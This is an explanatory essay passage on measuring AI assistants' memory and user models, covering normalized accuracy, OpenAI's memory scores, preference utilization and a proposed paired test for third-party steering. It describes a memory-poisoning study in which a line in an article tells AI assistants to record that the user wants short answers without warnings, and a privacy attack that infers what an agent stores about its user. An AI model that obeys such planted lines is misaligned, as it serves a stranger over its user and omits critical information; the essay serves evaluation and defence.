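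An assistant can also make its predictions come true, for example by listing the resort first because it expects the woman to choose it. The memory systems in the Taobao test couldn't do this because they worked from old logs. But the site's own rankings and promotions had probably influenced many of the recorded purchases. The test also counts someone who bought a tent for her brother as interested in tents.

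### Agreement with the person

A tester can also ask people what they prefer and compare their answers with the user model's. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect model would disagree with some of their answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) proposes a correction for this.

An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on social issues. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The participants answered the questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

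The model predicted 68.85% of the answers correctly. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Park and colleagues call normalized accuracy:

Normalized accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

The model therefore matched people 85% as well as they matched themselves. The correction matters most when consistency varies between topics. An assistant might predict 60% of someone's answers about both food and travel. If she repeats 90% of her food answers and 65% of her travel answers when asked again, the assistant scores 0.67 for food and 0.92 for travel, so most of its room for improvement is in food.

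The 0.85 overstates how well the model performs, because random answers would be right 27.03% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.33. Subtracting chance from both the numerator and denominator of the 0.85 gives 41.82 ÷ 54.22, or 0.77. On the original scale, a model that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The interview therefore added 0.14 to what a stereotype could provide, and that gain is the more useful number for a personal assistant.

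Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose someone prefers the coast but answers two surveys a little carelessly, randomly saying "coast" 80% of the time and "mountains" 20%. Her two answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "coast" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. It scores above 1.0 because it ignores the random variation in her answers. If she had really changed her mind between the surveys, dividing by her low consistency would have inflated the score of a model that missed the change.

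A later version of the study, run with Claude Opus 5.5, added a check on whether a profile describes a particular person or could describe anybody. The researchers had the model answer the survey with no information about the participant, then compared these generic answers with its other predictions. When the model was given only demographic facts, its predictions matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. When it was given the interview and survey data, they matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's own answers 73% of the time. The woman could check her assistant in a similar way. If its holiday suggestions are closer to what a new account gets than to the trips she likes, the user model is contributing very little.

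The simulations agreed with what participants said, but this didn't carry over to what participants did. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In the later version, none of the simulations predicted their choices more closely than guessing the group's average, and adding interviews and surveys didn't help. An assistant that describes the woman's values in words she would accept may still be wrong about which hotel she will pay for.

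High agreement also can't rule out outside influence, since the woman would sincerely report an induced preference in both surveys. If she saw the assistant's profile of her before answering, it may have affected her answer.

### What OpenAI's memory scores cover

Companies test memory mainly by whether it makes answers more useful. When OpenAI introduced the current version of dreaming in June 2026, it published results for three abilities. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores:

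| Ability | An example of success | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recommending a flash that fits the user's camera | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | Suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | Knowing that the user's trip to Singapore is over | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 2024 system, which relied only on saved memories, scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences, according to The Decoder. The 2026 system still failed to follow the preference in nearly three out of ten cases.

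OpenAI's three scores measure missed preferences well but barely measure false ones. Each of OpenAI's examples starts with a true fact about the user, and the answer succeeds if it uses that fact correctly. The post describes no test in which the user opened a page for someone else, forwarded a colleague's email or bought a present. A system that also recorded a wish to visit every resort in the user's browsing history could get the same scores, because none of the questions would reveal the false entries.

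A fuller set of tests would add cases in which the assistant should not use the information. For instance, after the woman has discussed her sister's wedding at the resort, the assistant should give the same suggestions for her own long weekend as it did before. An assistant that brought up the resort would lose a point, so developers could not raise the score simply by making the assistant use its memory more often.

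### Remembering a preference without using it

OpenAI's scores for recall and preferences come from different questions, so they can't show whether ChatGPT fails to follow a preference because it lost the information or because it has the information but doesn't use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) separated the two causes by testing each preference twice. It tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 simulated users.

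For a user with a pollen allergy, the first test simply asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The second asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A judge, GPT-5, compared the answer with one that the same model wrote without any memory, and passed it only if it took better account of the allergy. The measure of interest is:

Utilization rate = preferences recalled and acted on ÷ preferences recalled

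Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall, averaged over different ways of expressing them. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the full history and 54.6% when Mem0 managed its memory, perhaps because a short list of facts is easier to apply than a long transcript. Rates were lowest for health and therapy preferences, where ignoring one can do the most harm.

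Recall also depended on how users revealed a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of preferences that users stated outright, but only 49.0% of those that appeared in passing. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions sneezing in the park. A developer could raise the second figure by training the system to learn more from the emails users paste in. But all 1,000 preferences in the test belong to the user, so the test would not detect whether the system had also begun to record other people's allergies and tastes.

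If an assistant recalls a false preference but doesn't use it, the preference does no immediate harm. A tester who examines only the stored profile may therefore overestimate how much a third party has influenced the answers. Examining only the answers can also mislead, because an answer may match a preference by chance. Feng and colleagues found that when preferences appeared in passing, GPT-4o-mini could recall 9.1% of them but passed the second test for 14.4%, so it passed for at least 5% of the preferences without being able to recall them. In the same way, an assistant might suggest the resort simply because it is popular.

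### A paired test for outside steering

None of these measures isolates how much a page the user merely opened has changed the user model. Doing so requires comparing two histories that differ only in the page. *Remembered as Brief* uses such minimal pairs to study planted preferences for short answers. In both versions, the user asks for a two-line summary of the same news article, and the model writes notes about the user, but only one copy of the article contains an extra line telling AI assistants what to remember. The model later answers an unrelated question with those notes in its memory.

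The control version was essential for one model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The model saved a note about brevity in 65% of runs with the extra line, but also in 45% of runs without it, because the user had asked for a short summary. Without the control, a tester would have blamed the article for all 65%. Only the part of the planted preference about not wanting warnings could be clearly attributed to the line, appearing in 56% of runs with it and none without it.

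The same approach could work for ordinary pages that contain no instructions. One possible design starts with a set of conversations in which a user talks about her work, her family and her cooking but never about where she likes to go on holiday. The tester makes three copies of this history, each in its own account, and adds something different to each:

1. In the neutral copy, she opens a page about mending a dripping tap.
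2. In the page copy, she opens the resort's website, on a page of about the same length, and says nothing about it.
3. In the statement copy, she opens the page about the tap and writes, "I'd love to stay at that resort in California," giving its name.

The assistant then runs its usual consolidation. Afterwards, the tester looks at the stored profile and, in a new conversation, asks for ideas for a long weekend. Any web search must return the same saved pages each time. The tester calculates P, the share of runs in which the profile records a wish to stay at the resort, and A, the share in which the answer puts the resort first. An entry such as "opened the resort's website in May" doesn't count towards P, because it is true.

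Profile shift = P(page) − P(neutral)

Answer shift = A(page) − A(neutral)

Steering ratio = [A(page) − A(neutral)] ÷ [A(statement) − A(neutral)]

The steering ratio compares the influence of a page that she merely opened with that of her own words. It is 0 if the page has no effect on the answers and 1 if opening the page counts for as much as saying that she wants to go. With invented results, the test might produce this:

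| Copy of the history | Profile records the wish (P) | Answer puts the resort first (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 10% |
| Page | 32% | 28% |
| Statement | 92% | 70% |

The profile shift is 30 points and the answer shift is 18. The steering ratio is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.30, so opening the page moved the answers 30% as far as the statement did. The neutral copy shows that the assistant would have put the resort first 10% of the time anyway, so those answers shouldn't count as an effect of the page.

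The statement copy catches assistants that seem safe because they learn nothing. An assistant that never stores anything would have an answer shift of zero, but it would also ignore the user when she says where she wants to go. Its steering ratio would be zero divided by zero, so a tester should always report the shifts along with the ratio.

Measuring both the profile and the answers also helps locate a fault. If only the answers shift, the assistant may be reading the browsing history when it answers, as Gemini can do with emails and photos, or the visible profile may leave something out. If only the profile shifts, the false entry could still affect answers to other questions later. If both shift, deleting the entry and repeating the question would show whether the shifts are connected.

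*Remembered as Brief* contains enough data for a rough calculation of this kind. One of its experiments planted the line "prefers short, simple answers", and another put the same preference in the model's memory as though the user had stated it. The effect in each case is the rise in the share of later answers that leave out critical information:

| Model | Rise when a page planted it | Rise when the user stated it | Ratio |
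|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43 points | 47 points | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 points | 15 points | 1.13 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 points | 17 points | 0.35 |

For the first two models, a stranger's line in an article had about as much effect as the user's own preference. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the planted line, so such a high ratio is avoidable. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different controls. The article also contained an instruction to AI assistants, so a page of ordinary praise might have less effect.

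### How much steering is too much

Requiring a steering ratio of exactly zero would be too strict. Opening the resort's page is weak evidence that a user wants to go there, so an assistant that moves the resort slightly up the list may be guessing sensibly. The profile should meet a stricter standard, because an entry that records the wish as the user's own is wrong until she has endorsed it. Entries that label the wish as a guess should be counted separately.

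To decide how much opening such a page should change the assistant's answers, a tester could ask people who had opened one whether they wanted to go to the resort. Suppose 14% do, compared with 5% of similar people who hadn't opened the page. An assistant that treats a third of the people who opened it as eager to stay there is giving the page too much weight. Treating them exactly like everyone else ignores a little information, but third parties can't exploit that error.

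Another copy of the history could test whether the assistant uses an explanation when it has one. In this copy, the user opens the resort's page and then writes, "My sister is thinking of getting married here." The answer shift should fall to about zero. If it stays at 18 points, the assistant has the information it needs but is failing to attribute the visit to the sister's plans. A further copy could have the user open the page through ten of the resort's advertisements, to test whether the assistant counts one buyer's links as ten independent pieces of evidence.

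The test needs many subjects besides holidays, because a single resort may be unusually famous or its page unusually persuasive. *Remembered as Brief* uses 100 scenarios and averages the differences found within each one. To estimate the uncertainty, it redraws the scenarios at random 2,000 times and checks how much the average varies. With 100 scenarios and one answer to each, the 18-point answer shift in the invented example would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, if the answers were independent. Repeating the same question reduces the error caused by variation between answers, but only new scenarios can show whether the result holds for restaurants or shoes.

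People also have to check the scoring. In *Remembered as Brief*, two language models judged the answers and agreed on whether a critical item was present in 82% of cases, so the researchers counted an item as missing only when both models marked it missing. Judging whether an answer puts the resort first is easier than judging whether the entry "enjoys looking at coastal hotels" records a wish to stay in one. Human readers should settle a sample of entries like that one before a model scores the rest.

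The test shows whether the resort's page changed the assistant's picture of the user, but it can't detect a change in the user herself because it holds her statements fixed. Measuring whether months of suggestions have changed her tastes requires experiments on people, like the one on X's feed. The test would also be better if it used histories from real volunteers instead of invented ones. PersonaMem-v3 comes closer to this by resampling real social media events.

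### Auditing a profile that nobody can read

The tester needs to see the profile to run the profile half of the test. ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and some systems store a user model as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. In these cases, the tester has only the answers as evidence.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that someone who sees only an assistant's answers and actions can often work out what it has recorded about its user. Their method starts with a choice the request left open. If a user asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places and avoids steakhouses, it may have recorded that the user is vegetarian.

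A single answer could have other explanations, so the researchers next repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs. Even a consistent choice might come from how the request describes the restaurant, so they then change the task. For example, they might ask the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Vegetarian catering supports the explanation, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it. If the request had specified meat, the menu would not be evidence about the user model either way. Across four benchmarks, this method scored more than six times as high as the best other method the researchers tried.

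The woman could use the same reasoning on her own assistant. She might ask separately for weekend ideas, a novel for a train journey, and a picture for her hall, without mentioning the sea. If the suggestions keep involving the coast, the assistant has probably recorded something about it. She should also make the same requests from an account with no memory, in case the underlying model suggests seaside novels to everyone.

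Li and colleagues present their method as a privacy attack, because other people can use it too. A hotel that negotiates with the woman's agent could ask it a few ordinary questions and learn what she has told it in confidence. The researchers tested several defences, and those that only altered the agent's responses still leaked much of the information. A stronger defence, which kept track of earlier requests, revealed less but made the agent worse at personalized tasks. A user model can only help its user by changing what the assistant does, and an auditor or an outsider can observe those changes.
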